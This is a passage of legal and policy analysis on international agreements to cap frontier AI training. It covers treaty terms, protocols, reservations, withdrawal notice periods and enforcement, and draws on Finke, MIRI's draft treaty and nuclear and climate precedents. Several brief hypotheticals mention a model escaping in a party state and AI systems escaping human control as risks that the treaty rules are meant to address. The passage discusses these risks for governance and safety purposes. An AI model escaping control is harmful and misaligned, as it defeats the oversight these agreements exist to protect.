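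The argument would probably fail. Developers use test results to improve their models, so testing is related to development, and checking a particular company's product is hardly basic research. The revised agreement also covers only work between governments, whereas companies hold the models. China IPR's *The Revised US-China Science and Technology Agreement* (2025) criticises this exclusion, arguing that the private sector is more vulnerable than government scientists when relations are bad. Even if the lawyer won the argument, American officials would have to clear the project in a review led by the White House. Joint testing therefore needs its own legal basis.

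The scope can shrink further without an amendment, because cooperation under the agreement is subject to each country's laws and regulations. CSIS warns that both countries' export controls have spread to almost every field. China IPR found that where the English text says "regulations", the Chinese text uses a word for lower-ranking rules, which might let officials undo the agreement's protections for inventions without a cabinet decision. An AI agreement in two languages could have the same problem with words such as "model", "incident" or "deployment", so it should define them in both.

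The agreement runs until August 2029 and was still in operation in May 2026, when *Shifting tech landscape* (2026), from the Chinese state news agency ECNS, described a "narrower but continuing framework". Deborah Seligsohn, a political scientist at Villanova University, had suggested in The Philadelphia Inquirer (2024) that the Biden administration added safeguards to make the agreement acceptable to its successor. The agreement survived the change of president, even though Marco Rubio, who had opposed renewal as a senator, became secretary of state. Its narrow scope may have helped. Officials may also have left it in place because they rarely used it, as CSIS described cooperation between the two governments as highly constrained in 2025.

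### Two treaties with a fixed term

The Kyoto Protocol's first limits on emissions covered 2008 to 2012. In December 2012, three weeks before those limits ran out, its parties adopted an amendment in Doha with new limits for 2013 to 2020. The amendment needed acceptance by three quarters of the parties, or 144, and did not reach that number until October 2020. It entered into force on 31 December 2020, the last day of the period it covered.

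The parties had prepared for a delay by agreeing at Doha that states could apply the amendment provisionally, and that the others would carry out their commitments from January 2013 in line with their national laws. The European Union already had legislation to cut its emissions by 2020. Entry into force on the last day still gave the final accounting a treaty basis.

This worked because the limit was a total over eight years, which governments can add up afterwards and, within limits, correct by buying allowances from one another. A state that exceeds a cap on training runs cannot make up for it later, because the model already exists, so a cap that took effect on the last day of its term would have done nothing. The drafter of an AI agreement should therefore count the term from entry into force rather than set it in calendar years.

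New START limited the United States and Russia to 1,550 deployed strategic warheads each and ran for ten years from February 2011. The parties could extend it by no more than five years. Presidents Biden and Putin extended it for the full five years in February 2021, two days before it would have expired. Biden did not need another Senate vote because the Senate had approved the extension clause with the rest of the treaty. A further extension would have required an amendment.

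In February 2023 Putin suspended Russia's participation in New START, though the Russian Foreign Ministry said later that day that Russia would keep to the treaty's limits on warheads and launchers. Much of the verification had already stopped.

| What New START provided | When it ended |
|---|---|
| Up to 18 on-site inspections a year by each side | March 2020, because of the pandemic; Russia refused to resume them in August 2022 |
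| Exchange of detailed data on weapons twice a year | After the exchange of September 2022 |
| Notices when a missile or bomber moved or changed status | Early 2023 from Russia, June 2023 from the United States |
| The limits themselves, and the ban on interfering with satellites that monitored them | 5 February 2026 |

Inspectors had been absent for almost six years when New START expired, and the expiry removed Washington's legal basis for demanding their return. The United States and Russia kept a separate 1988 agreement on notifying each other of missile launches, which did not depend on New START's term. An AI incident channel would be safer in a separate agreement of that kind than as a chapter of a treaty that sets a temporary cap.

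### Narrower deals between some of the parties

Japan and Russia never accepted the Doha amendment, but they remained parties to the Kyoto Protocol. The same treaty therefore imposed limits for 2013 to 2020 on some parties but not others. Several rules in the Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties allow such arrangements.

Suppose states A, B and C are parties to a treaty that requires them to report AI incidents to one another within 72 hours. A and B want to conclude a protocol that shortens the deadline to 24 hours and adds an exchange of test results, but C refuses to join.

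Article 30 determines which treaty applies when treaties on the same subject have different parties. If two states are parties to both treaties, the later one prevails wherever they conflict. If one state is a party to both and the other to only one, the treaty they share applies between them.

| States | Text that applies | Deadline | Exchange of test results |
|---|---|---|---|
| A and B | Old treaty as changed by the protocol | 24 hours | Yes |
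| A and C | Old treaty | 72 hours | No |
| B and C | Old treaty | 72 hours | No |

If a model escapes in A at noon on Monday, A must inform B by noon on Tuesday and C by noon on Thursday.

Article 41 sets the conditions under which some parties to a treaty may change it between themselves. A and B may do so if the treaty allows it. If the treaty does not address such changes, they may still make one if it does not affect C's rights or duties and does not undermine the purpose of the treaty as a whole. They normally have to tell C what they intend to change. The 24-hour protocol meets these conditions because C still receives every report it is owed under the old treaty.

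Now suppose that the old treaty also caps training runs at 10²⁵ FLOP, and that A and B agree to let each other train up to 10²⁶. Article 41 does not allow this. A can report an incident to B on one day and to C on another, but a training run is the same size for every party. If A trains a model above the old cap, it breaches the old treaty towards C, so loosening the cap requires every party's consent. States can generally tighten a cap among themselves, since the other parties lose nothing. A and B could, for example, lawfully agree on a cap of 10²⁴.

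A protocol can also give a state conflicting obligations. If A promised B in the protocol to keep certain incident reports secret, but the old treaty required A to send them to C, A would have to break one of the two. Article 30 confirms that the old treaty still governs relations between A and C, but it does not release A from its promise to B. The drafters can avoid this by stating that the protocol is subject to the old treaty, which then prevails if the two conflict.

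Reservations can also give the parties to one treaty different duties. Suppose that C joins the incident treaty with a reservation excluding its military laboratories, and A accepts it. A and C then don't have to report military incidents to each other, because a reservation works in both directions. A and B must still report theirs to each other. If B objects to the reservation, the result between B and C is usually much the same. B can also declare that the treaty will not apply between itself and C at all, but objecting states rarely do this, and B would then lose C's civilian reports as well.

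This reciprocity does little to protect a cap. If C excluded its military laboratories from the limit on training runs, A could exclude its own in return, and both would race in secret. Such a reservation would probably be incompatible with the treaty's purpose, but states often disagree about what that purpose is. The safest course is to forbid reservations to the cap and permit them to lesser duties. A treaty can also list the permitted choices in advance, as the Council of Europe's AI convention does for the treatment of private companies.

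Protocols and reservations let the United States and China accept different obligations under one agreement. Both could accept a basic duty to report incidents, while the United States and its allies also exchanged test results under a protocol. But these tools make an agreement more complex. Ten parties form 45 pairs, and the duties may differ from pair to pair, so an official who learns of an incident may have to look up whom to notify first. It would help if a secretariat kept a single, current table of duties.

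### When a cap should end

Setting an end date for a cap on AI training is difficult because nobody knows when larger models will be safe enough to build. *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI* (Finke, 2026) compares ways of deciding when to relax such a cap. Finke assumes a limit on training compute similar to the one in MIRI's draft. In his scenario, the NATO countries and China are parties, but a few states that could eventually build frontier models are not. He calls any rule for raising the limit a *relaxation condition*. He surveyed treaties, including the main nuclear arms agreements, and found none with criteria for ending the whole treaty once it had achieved its purpose.

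Finke rates seven approaches on four qualities. *Accuracy* means that the limit rises only when the risks have fallen, and *verifiability* means that everyone can tell whether the parties have met the condition. *Sovereignty* is how much freedom each state keeps, and *precedent* is how well similar rules have worked. He considers accuracy the most important, followed by sovereignty, verifiability and precedent.

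| What would relax or end the limit | Accuracy | Verifiability | Sovereignty | Precedent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing specified | Medium | High | Low | Medium |
| A fixed date | Low | High | Medium | High |
| Extraordinary events that justify a state in leaving | Low | Low | High | Medium |
| A period without AI incidents | Medium | High | Medium | Low |
| A joint global AI project | Medium | High | Low | Low |
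| Progress in safety research and society's preparedness | High | Medium | Medium | Low |
| Conditions that the parties write later | Not rated | Not rated | High | Medium |

The ratings are one researcher's judgment, and some look generous. Finke rates an incident-free period as highly verifiable, but he also warns that someone who wanted to keep the limit could deliberately cause incidents. A quiet period under the cap would also provide little evidence about larger models that nobody had yet trained. A joint global project would let states slow down together, but if the condition required a particular state to join, that state could keep the limit in place by refusing.

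Progress in preparedness gets the highest rating for accuracy, but it is hard to turn into a legal test. Finke gives an example from research on resistance to misuse, in which testers spent 3,000 hours trying to make an AI system produce harmful output and none succeeded on all ten test cases. When the researchers opened the challenge to the public, several people did so within five days. A treaty that raised the limit after the first result would have raised it too early. A council of experts could judge the evidence instead, but governments may not accept its view of how much risk is tolerable.

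Finke therefore recommends a combination in which the limit would apply for five years while a new organisation proposed conditions for relaxing it. The conditions would have to address AI systems that escape human control, catastrophic misuse and severe social disruption. If the parties could not agree on the conditions after five years, they could extend the agreement by two years or let it end. A state could also withdraw earlier in extraordinary circumstances.

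He models this on the 1985 ozone convention, but his version puts the limits before the research because AI develops much faster than the ozone layer thins. His ratings alone do not support this recommendation, since he rates a fixed date low on the quality he values most and gives conditions written later no rating on that quality. The five years are meant to allow time to find a better rule.

Finke also mistakenly calls relaxation conditions a type of treaty reservation. A single state makes a reservation, whereas a condition for raising the limit belongs in the treaty itself and applies to every party.

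### The case for and against a short term

A short term can bring in states that would refuse a permanent commitment. In the 1960s, the United States and the Soviet Union proposed a nuclear non-proliferation treaty that would last indefinitely. Italy and West Germany, which would have to give up the option of building a bomb, objected to its length. The negotiators settled on 25 years, followed by a conference to decide how much longer the treaty should last. Both countries joined, and in 1995 the parties extended the treaty indefinitely. The political scientist Barbara Koremenos used this case in *Loosening the Ties that Bind* (2001) to argue that states choose limited terms when they cannot predict who will gain from an agreement. The gains from an agreement on AI are also very hard to predict.

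A short term also forces governments to review the limit before it becomes ineffective. Suppose, for illustration, that better algorithms halve the compute needed for a given capability every year. After five years, a developer could achieve with 10²⁴ FLOP what originally took 32 times as much, so an unchanged cap would allow more capable models than it did when it was agreed.

Finke himself raises the main objection. If developers expect the agreement to end, they can spend its last years preparing for a much larger effort and lobby governments as the renewal decision approaches. The naval treaties between the world wars ended this way. The major naval powers had agreed not to start building battleships before the end of 1936. Britain began building two on 1 January 1937. Japan, which had announced in 1934 that it would leave the system, had by then spent two years designing the *Yamato*,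 a battleship nearly twice as heavy as the treaties had allowed.

AI developers could move even faster. A company that had collected 100,000 chips, each sustaining 4 × 10¹⁴ operations a second, could complete a training run of 10²⁶ FLOP, a hundred times the limit in MIRI's draft, within 29 days of the agreement's expiry. Inspectors might see the data centres being built, but a simple cap on training runs would not prohibit their construction. Finke concludes that the agreement might have to restrict such preparations too, which would make it harder to enforce.

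A more ordinary danger is that governments renew an agreement late, as happened repeatedly with the US–China science agreement. It lapsed for about three months in 2017 and for 108 days in 2024. *Scientific and technical cooperation* (2023), a library's record of the 2023 extension, gives the date of signature as 31 August, only a few days late. Such a gap is a nuisance for weather research, but if a cap had lapsed for 108 days, the company with 100,000 chips would have had time for three full training runs. A five-year agreement also outlasts the American presidential term in which it starts, so the renewal may fall to a president who opposed it.

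Finke's proposal faces this danger because the agreement ends unless the parties agree to continue. Any state whose consent is needed could end the cap by refusing, or demand a concession for staying, much as Russia did before ratifying the Kyoto Protocol. The non-proliferation treaty avoided this by letting a majority of the parties decide the extension for all.

A drafter can keep the regular review and change what happens if the parties fail to agree. Incident reporting needs no end date, because it gives nobody a reason to wait for the expiry. For the cap, the clause could read:

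> Article 7, on training runs, applies for five years from its entry into force. It then continues for two-year periods unless two thirds of the parties decide, at least one year before a period ends, to end it. If they decide to end it, the limit rises tenfold when that period ends and tenfold again in each of the next two years. The limit lapses one year after the last increase.

If governments miss a deadline under this clause, the cap stays in place. The gradual increases make hoarding chips less worthwhile, because no developer can start a training run a hundred times larger than the old limit in the first month. A hesitant state would probably object that the other parties could keep it under the cap forever. It would accept the clause only if it had the right to withdraw unilaterally, and the value of the cap would then depend on how easily states could use that right.

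## Handling a withdrawal

When a state announces that it is leaving an AI treaty, the other parties need to know whether it has the right to leave and when its duties end. They should look first in the treaty. If the treaty doesn't answer these questions, the Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties applies, or customary law for a state like the United States that never joined the convention.

### Finding a right to leave

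Article 54 of the law-of-treaties convention allows a state to leave a treaty on the treaty's own terms, or at any time if all the parties agree. Most modern treaties have an exit clause. The Council of Europe's AI convention lets any party leave without giving a reason, but arms control treaties usually require one. A typical example is Article X of the nuclear non-proliferation treaty (NPT), reproduced in UNODA's *Treaty on the Non-Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons (NPT)*. It allows a party to leave if it decides that "extraordinary events, related to the subject matter of this Treaty" have jeopardised its supreme interests. The party must explain those events in a notice to the other parties and the UN Security Council three months in advance.

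Under Article 56 of the Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties, a party may not leave a treaty that has no exit clause unless the parties meant to allow exit or the nature of the treaty implies a right to leave. A party leaving under either exception must give at least twelve months' notice. In August 1997, North Korea tried to leave the International Covenant on Civil and Political Rights, which has no exit clause. The UN Secretary-General, as depositary, replied that it could leave only if every other party agreed. North Korea stayed, and in 2000 it sent the UN a report on how it was carrying out the covenant.

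It is hard to predict how Article 56 would apply to a treaty that caps AI training but has no exit clause. The withdrawing state could argue that arms control treaties nearly always allow exit, so this one must too. The other parties could reply that because nearly every similar treaty has an exit clause, the negotiators of this one must have left it out on purpose. Drafters who want to forbid exit should therefore say so in the text.

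Another party's breach can also release a state from its duties, though seldom from the treaty itself. Article 60 requires a *material* breach, meaning a repudiation of the treaty or a violation of a provision essential to its purpose. The injured party may end a two-party treaty, but ending a larger one takes the agreement of all the parties except the violator. A single party to a larger treaty can only suspend it, towards the violator if the breach specially affects that party, or towards everyone if the breach radically changes every party's position. A secret training run far above an agreed cap would probably meet the last condition, because it would defeat the purpose of the limits all the others had accepted. Another state could then resume training, but it would still be a party and could not obstruct the treaty's revival.

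Governments that want to leave a treaty permanently tend to use its exit clause even when they allege a breach. In February 2019, the United States suspended the Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces Treaty over a Russian missile and also gave the six months' notice required for withdrawal. It left that August without having to prove the breach. Russia announced in 2025 that it would no longer abide by the treaty's limits either, as Scher and colleagues note.

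The last possibility is a fundamental change of circumstances. Article 62 requires that the parties did not foresee the change, that the old circumstances were an essential basis of their consent, and that the change radically transforms the obligations still to be performed. Finke suggests that an AI treaty might meet this test if a state outside it gained a realistic chance of building more advanced AI than the parties. That seems doubtful, because anyone drafting a cap today foresees outsiders catching up, and Finke's own scenario assumes that some capable states stay out. The parties' obligation would also still be to keep training runs below the limit, although honouring it would be more dangerous.

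Courts have been strict about accepting changed circumstances as a ground for ending or suspending a treaty. Hungary tried to end a 1977 treaty with Czechoslovakia on building dams on the Danube, citing the fall of communism, the project's shrinking profits and new environmental knowledge. In *Gabčíkovo–Nagymaros* (1997), the International Court of Justice rejected all of these reasons and said that such a plea should succeed only in exceptional cases. But a year later, in *Racke*, the EU's highest court accepted that the war in Yugoslavia had entitled the European Community to suspend a trade agreement with the country.

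Under Article 65, a state that wants to stop performing because of a breach or changed circumstances must first tell the other parties in writing what it intends to do and why, then wait at least three months, except in cases of special urgency. If another party objects, the parties must seek a peaceful settlement. A state that uses an exit clause only has to follow the clause and send a formal instrument. If the head of state, head of government or foreign minister did not sign the instrument, the other parties may ask to see full powers. Under Article 68, the withdrawing state can revoke its notice at any time before it takes effect.

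### What remains after an exit

Article 70 applies the same rule when one state withdraws as when the whole treaty ends. The withdrawing state has no further obligations under the treaty, but it remains responsible for what it did as a party. Under Article 43, it also keeps any duty it has independently of the treaty, for example under customary law.

A state can sometimes avoid breaching a treaty by leaving before the other parties check compliance. The Kyoto Protocol required Canada to keep its average emissions for 2008 to 2012 below their 1990 level, but its emissions were far above that. Its environment minister put the cost of complying at about 14 billion Canadian dollars. Canada gave notice on 15 December 2011, and its withdrawal took effect a year later, sixteen days before the period ended, so the final compliance check never applied to it. If an AI treaty limits a state's total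 training compute over several years, it should require a departing state to account for its compute use up to the day it leaves and make up any excess.

A treaty usually stays in force after a withdrawal, even if fewer parties remain than it needed to enter into force. Under Article 55 of the Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties, if the Council of Europe's AI convention came into force with five parties and one left, it would still bind the other four. The same rule could keep a party bound by a cap after a key state has left. Suppose a cap takes effect only after China and the United States have both ratified it, and China later leaves. The United States would remain bound until it had given notice and its own notice period had ended. Drafters can change the default, as they did in the Genocide Convention of 1948, which lapses if withdrawals leave fewer than sixteen parties. A less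 drastic rule for a cap would let every other party leave on the same day as a named key state.

### Who can take the United States out of a treaty

The US Constitution requires the Senate's consent for making a treaty but has no rule for leaving one. In December 1978 President Carter announced that he would end the defence treaty with Taiwan after the one year's notice the treaty required. Senator Barry Goldwater and other members of Congress sued. In *Goldwater v. Carter* (1979), the Supreme Court ordered the lower court to dismiss the case, but no majority agreed on the reason. Four justices called the dispute a political question that judges should leave to the president and Congress. A fifth, Lewis Powell, thought the case premature because Congress as a body had not yet confronted the president. Only William Brennan would have ruled that Carter had the power to end the treaty, and he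 relied on the president's authority to recognise foreign governments.

The legal question is therefore still open, although presidents have acted alone ever since. Congress has tried to limit them. A law of December 2019 required 120 days' notice to Congress before the United States left the Open Skies Treaty on observation flights. The Trump administration notified the other parties in May 2020 without waiting the 120 days, and government lawyers argued that the law was unconstitutional. Since December 2023, another law has barred the president from leaving NATO without the approval of two thirds of the Senate or an act of Congress, but no court has tested that law. Congress could pass a similar one for an AI treaty, but other governments would be unwise to rely on it.

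China's law is clearer, at least on paper. Withdrawing from a treaty follows the same procedure as concluding it, so the Standing Committee would normally decide whether to leave a treaty it had ratified.

### North Korea's two notices

North Korea joined the NPT in 1985. In February 1993 the head of the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) asked for a special inspection of sites that North Korea had not opened to inspectors. North Korea refused, and on 12 March it gave notice that it was leaving the treaty. It cited a military exercise by South Korea and the United States and a lack of objectivity among the inspectors (Bunn and Timerbaev, 2005). North Korea also had a separate safeguards agreement, under which inspectors check that nuclear material stays in peaceful use. According to the IAEA, its board found North Korea in breach of that agreement on 1 April and reported it to the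 Security Council. The Council called on North Korea to comply, with China and Pakistan abstaining.

According to a history on a United Nations website, the United States persuaded North Korea to suspend its withdrawal from the NPT on 11 June 1993, one day before it was to take effect. North Korea then claimed a status that the treaty does not provide for. In a letter published by the UN Security Council (1994), it argued that its safeguards agreement had been "as good as suspended" since 12 June 1993, although it had not left the treaty.

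On 10 January 2003, North Korea revived its 1993 notice of withdrawal from the NPT. Its statement, reproduced in Atomic Archive's *Text of North Korea's Statement on NPT Withdrawal*, declared an "automatic and immediate effectuation" of the withdrawal. By its count, it had already served all but one day of the three-month notice period in 1993, so it was out on 11 January. A fresh three-month notice would have ended on 10 April, as the Acronym Institute, a British disarmament group, pointed out. Bunn and Rhinelander explain in *NPT Withdrawal* that the notice period was meant to let the Security Council deal with any exit that might threaten peace, but North Korea's method left the Council only one day to do so.

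The later date is the better reading. The law-of-treaties convention lets a state revoke a notice but has no rule for pausing one, and the notice days that passed in 1993 were of no use to the other parties in 2003. Yet this reading may not have kept North Korea in the treaty for long. Kirgis (2003), in *North Korea's Withdrawal from the Nuclear Nonproliferation Treaty*, observed that Article X lets each party judge for itself whether extraordinary events have occurred. Customary law may require it to judge in good faith, but the treaty has no procedure for checking. Kirgis also noted that Article X words the notice period as a promise, not a condition of leaving. A state that gave too little notice might therefore be out at once and owe only reparation to anyone it had harmed.

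The parties to the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT) have avoided a formal decision on North Korea's withdrawal, contrary to Finke's claim that the United Nations does not recognise it. At a meeting in 2003, the chair kept North Korea's nameplate in his custody so that nobody had to rule on whether to display it. The International Peace Institute's *North Korea and the NPT* (2010) still listed North Korea's status as an issue for that year's review conference.

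Thirty-nine states, including the United States, China and Russia, proposed clearer rules in an NPT Review Conference working paper, *Addressing Withdrawal from the Treaty on the Non-Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons* (2015). The three-month notice period would run from the day the withdrawing state sent its formal notice, and no declaration could shorten it. The conference ended without an agreed outcome and did not adopt the proposal. The drafters of an AI treaty could include the same rules from the start, and add that a suspended notice lapses.

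### The American exits from the ABM Treaty and the Paris Agreement

The Anti-Ballistic Missile (ABM) Treaty of 1972 restricted the defences that the United States and the Soviet Union could build against each other's long-range missiles. President George W. Bush gave the required six months' notice in December 2001, and the withdrawal took effect on 13 June 2002. In a public statement that Finke quotes, Bush cited the risk of "future terrorist or rogue-state missile attacks", a threat from actors who had never been parties to the treaty. He did not accuse Russia of a breach. President Putin called the decision a mistake, but Russia did not contest the American right to leave. The clause on extraordinary events thus let the United States withdraw in response to a threat from outsiders, which Article 62 might well not have allowed.

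The notice period also gave the United States time to prepare. Two days after the exit, it began building silos for interceptor missiles at Fort Greely in Alaska. A state leaving a cap on training runs could move even faster, since its chips might already be installed.

The Paris Agreement was designed to delay departures. Under Article 28, a party cannot give notice of withdrawal during its first three years, and withdrawal takes effect a year after notice. President Trump announced in June 2017 that the United States would leave, but it could not give notice until 4 November 2019 and remained a party until 4 November 2020. President Biden moved to rejoin on his first day in office, and the United States became a party again on 19 February 2021, 107 days after it left. The delay kept the United States in the agreement for almost all of Trump's first term, but it did not keep American climate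 policy in place, because the agreement does not oblige a party to achieve its emissions target.

When Trump returned to office in January 2025, he ordered a second US exit from the Paris Agreement and declared that the United States would treat it as effective immediately. The UN recorded the notice on 27 January 2025 and the exit a year later. The United States had claimed, much as North Korea did in 2003, that it could override a notice period by declaration.

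In January 2026 Trump also ordered the United States to leave the 1992 climate convention. The convention requires a year's notice, so the exit cannot take effect before January 2027. Leaving would make it harder to rejoin the Paris Agreement, because only parties to the convention may join the agreement. A future president would have to rejoin the convention, which takes effect for a new party after 90 days, and then wait another 30 days for the agreement. Biden waited only 30 days in total. The Senate consented to the convention in 1992, but lawyers disagree about whether a president could rely on that vote to rejoin. An AI framework convention could avoid this problem by opening its incident-reporting protocol to states outside the convention.

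### Four months' notice or twelve

| Agreement or proposal | Notice period | Grounds for leaving |
|---|---|---|
| Non-proliferation treaty | 3 months | Extraordinary events |
| Council of Europe AI convention | A little over 3 months | None needed |
| Finke's proposal | 4 months | Extraordinary events |
| ABM Treaty | 6 months | Extraordinary events |
| Paris Agreement | 1 year, after 3 years as a party | None needed |
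| 2017 treaty banning nuclear weapons | 12 months, longer if the leaver is in an armed conflict | Extraordinary events |
| MIRI's draft | 12 months | Extraordinary events |
| Washington Naval Treaty | 2 years, for an end no earlier than December 1936 | None needed |

Finke starts from the case he thinks most likely to make a state leave. A non-party that was far behind obtains enough chips for a training run at the treaty's limit and starts to build a data centre for them. The fastest frontier data centre so far took about four months to build, and the fastest planned build of a one-gigawatt data centre is twelve months. If the outsider's construction takes four months, a party that gives four months' notice on the day it starts is free to train when the outsider is. With twelve months' notice, the party would have to wait eight months longer. Finke therefore recommends a four-month notice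 period. He adds that this falls at the 28th percentile of the notice periods in 86 international agreements studied by Barbara Koremenos and Allison Nau, so roughly seven in ten required at least as much notice.

His calculation depends on where the limit is. He assumes that a run at the limit would need about as much compute as one American data centre contributes to a current frontier model. MIRI's limit is so much lower that an outsider with a thousand standard AI chips could reach it in about a month, without building anything. Under that limit, even four months would be too long for the party that wanted to keep up.

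Finke also focuses mainly on the state that leaves, but the notice period has to protect the states that remain. Suppose the leaving state has 100,000 chips and can train a model with a hundred times MIRI's compute limit within 29 days of its exit. With four months' notice, the other states have about five months between the announcement and the finished model, and they may well use that time to prepare to leave too. If a second state gives notice in the same week as the first, both will be free of the agreement in the same week, so a single announcement could start a race.

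Twelve months' notice would allow time for negotiation, and perhaps for a change of government. MIRI asks for this period mainly to give inspectors time to deal with the withdrawing party's chips. But unlike the NPT, its draft does not require that party to state which events led it to leave, and the notice goes only to the treaty's technical body. Without stated reasons, the other parties would find it harder to offer a remedy.

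Finke's treaty history contains errors that affect his argument. He gives the NPT's notice period as six months, but Article X requires three. He also writes that Japan ended the Washington Naval Treaty, which five powers signed in February 1922, "at the end of the 24-year period", which would have been 1946. Japan gave notice in December 1934, and the treaty ended in December 1936.

Finke cites the Washington treaty's relative success as a reason to omit an exit clause if no outsider could build frontier AI. But that treaty is hardly a precedent for one that nobody may leave, because it had an unusually destructive exit clause. After the minimum term, any of its five parties could end the treaty for all of them by giving notice, without stating a reason.

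### Can duties outlast membership?

Under Article XV of MIRI's draft, a withdrawing party must spend the twelve months before its exit cooperating with the others until they can certify that it will be unable to develop dangerous AI. It must hand over or permanently disable its chipmaking equipment and every group of AI chips more powerful than sixteen of Nvidia's H100s. It would lose nearly all its capacity to train new models or run existing ones. After the exit, it would still face the draft's Protective Actions, which include military strikes. Scher and colleagues acknowledge that these conditions go beyond what they readily found in earlier treaties.

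The duty to give up the chips is lawful in principle, because a state that has given notice remains a party until the notice period ends. If it keeps the chips, it breaches the treaty while still bound, and under Article 70 its responsibility for that breach survives the exit. But the draft has the weakness that Kirgis found in the NPT, because it makes the handover a promise rather than a condition of leaving. A state could leave after twelve months with all its chips, owing reparation that nobody could collect. The drafters could instead let an exit take effect only once inspectors have certified the handover. The Executive Council's members would then need a deadline for their decision, or they could hold a state in the treaty by never certifying the handover.

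A treaty can also impose duties that continue after a state leaves. Article 70 allows this because it releases a departing state "unless the treaty otherwise provides", and the state consented to the treaty's terms when it joined. Under the Energy Charter Treaty, for example, a state that leaves must protect existing foreign investments for another twenty years. Italy left at the start of 2016, but a British oil company could still bring a claim the following year over a refused drilling permit. Arbitrators awarded the company about €190 million in 2022, though a review panel annulled the award in 2025 because of a problem with one of the arbitrators.

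Inspections can also continue after a state withdraws, if drafters don't tie them to membership. North Korea's safeguards agreement was to remain in force only "as long as" North Korea was a party to the NPT, so a valid exit would end both. In 2015, the 39 states proposed that nuclear equipment supplied from abroad stay under inspection for its whole lifetime, even if the buyer left the treaty. They also proposed that suppliers be able to demand that the withdrawing state return or dismantle the equipment. Suppliers would secure these terms through their own agreements with buyers. Chip exporters could similarly make each sale conditional on inspections for the lifetime of the chips. This would work for imported chips, but not for those that China or the United States makes at home.

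Scher and colleagues cite Security Council Resolution 1718 as a precedent for a state remaining exposed to Protective Actions after it withdraws. The Council adopted the resolution after North Korea's nuclear test of October 2006, more than three years after the country withdrew from the NPT. The resolution imposed sanctions and ordered North Korea to comply with the duties of NPT parties and the terms of its safeguards agreement. At first sight, the treaty seems to have still bound North Korea after its exit.

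However, the authority for the order came from Chapter VII of the UN Charter, and North Korea had been a UN member since 1991. Kirgis had explained in January 2003 that the Council could impose sanctions even if the withdrawal was valid. The resolution therefore shows that the Security Council can act against a state that has left a treaty, as it can against any UN member, whether or not that member ever joined the treaty. It does not show that a treaty's parties can themselves enforce it against a former member, let alone by force. Scher and colleagues concede that the sanctions failed to stop North Korea's nuclear programme. The precedent is weaker still for China or the United States, which can veto Security Council resolutions.

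### Easy exit or costly exit

States join more readily if they know they can leave. Suppose, with invented figures, that a state expects to gain 5 units a year from a ten-year cap, but sees a 30% chance that an outsider will overtake the parties after five years, in which case it would lose 40 units a year under the cap. If it can never leave, its expected result over the ten years is −17.5, so it stays out. If it can leave on a year's notice, the expected result is 30.5, and on four months' notice it is 38.5. The right to leave therefore adds 48 units, while shortening the notice adds only 8 more. That favours MIRI's twelve months' notice over Finke's four, unless the state fears that a single year behind an outsider could be fatal.

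An easy exit also gives every party a threat to use in negotiations. A key state could demand looser rules each year in return for staying, and the others could never be sure that the cap would last long enough to justify what they had given up. Severe consequences for leaving make the threat less credible. But if they are as severe as in MIRI's Article XV, a government that foresees any chance of leaving may refuse to join, or hide some of its chips beforehand.

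Scher and colleagues mention ways to penalise a state for leaving without needing its cooperation. China and the United States could install switches that let each permanently disable the other's chips, or place their main data centres in third countries that could confiscate them. Both ideas create risks for states that stay. A government could use the switch during a war unrelated to the agreement, and whoever controlled the host country would control the data centres.

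The threat of force can also push a state to withdraw. Iran is still a party to the NPT, but after American and Israeli attacks on its nuclear sites, some members of its parliament introduced a bill to leave, according to Tehran Times' *Iranian lawmakers push bill to exit NPT*. They invoked the clause on extraordinary events, and a committee spokesman said that the treaty had "brought us no benefit". Press TV's *NPT withdrawal a 'serious national demand' in Iran* (2026) reported that a senior member of parliament was still pressing for withdrawal in November 2026. Both outlets support the Iranian government's line, and such talk may be partly a bargaining tactic. Even so, a party that suffered a mistaken Protective Action under MIRI's draft could obviously cite it as an extraordinary event.

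Drafters can remove one good reason for leaving an agreement by planning for what non-parties might do. The London Naval Treaty of 1930 had an "escalator" clause that let a party exceed its limits if a non-party's shipbuilding threatened its security, and the other parties could then build more in proportion. The 1936 treaty that replaced it had a similar clause. When Japan, which had stayed out, refused to reveal its battleship plans, Britain, France and the United States raised the maximum battleship size from 35,000 to 45,000 tons in June 1938 without leaving the treaty. The clause gave the three governments a lawful alternative to withdrawal, although the naval race continued and the clause did not preserve the limits for long.

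An AI treaty could combine a moderately slow exit with an escalator:

> A party may leave by giving all other parties twelve months' written notice and stating its reasons. It remains bound by the whole treaty until the notice period ends. If it revokes or suspends its notice, that notice has no further effect. For five years after the party leaves, inspectors keep their access to any data centre it declared while it was bound. If a non-party prepares a training run above the limit, any party may call a meeting within seven days. Two thirds of the parties, including China and the United States, may then raise the limit for all parties for up to one year.

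A withdrawing party would keep its chips under this clause, which makes the clause more acceptable but less safe than MIRI's Article XV. Inspectors could report that a former party was training a larger model, but they could not stop the training.

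## Enforcing the agreement among those who are bound

A state can stay in an agreement and still break it. The other parties then have to detect the breach, establish it convincingly enough for governments to act, and find a lawful response that makes the violator stop. They can succeed at one step and fail at the next. The UN Security Council had a team to identify who was using chemical weapons in Syria's civil war, but Russia vetoed the renewal of its mandate in late 2017. The parties to the Chemical Weapons Convention then gave the task to the convention's own organisation, by 82 votes to 24. In April 2020 its investigators concluded that the Syrian air force had used sarin and chlorine. A year later the parties imposed only a mild penalty, suspending Syria's voting rights.

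A missing key state weakens each step in a different way.

| Step | What the parties need | What they lose if the United States or China stays out |
|---|---|---|
| Detecting a breach | Inspections, satellites, informants | Entry to its data centres, and what its intelligence services know about everyone else |
| Establishing it | A body whose decision governments accept | Its vote in favour of the finding, though it keeps its veto in the Security Council |
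| Responding | Benefits that they can withdraw | Its market and its exports, to which the violator may still have access |

### Detecting a hidden training run

Missing parties weaken inspections most. The Korea Times' *AI race needs a brake pedal* (2026), an opinion article, puts the American share of the world's AI computing capacity at roughly 75%, China's at 15% and the EU's at about 5%. If those figures are roughly right, inspectors under a treaty without the United States would have no right to enter the sites that hold most of the world's AI chips.

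The parties would also lose American intelligence, which treaty bodies have relied on before. When the International Atomic Energy Agency demanded its special inspection of North Korea in February 1993, it showed its board American satellite pictures of the suspected sites. Article X of MIRI's draft treaty similarly leaves most of the searching to the parties' own intelligence services, which can pass what they find to the treaty's technical body. The draft also protects whistleblowers. It cancels any non-disclosure agreement that would stop an employee from reporting a violation, and it obliges parties to offer informants and their families asylum. A non-party is not bound by these provisions, so its engineers could still flee abroad with evidence, but the treaty would not protect them from prosecution at home.

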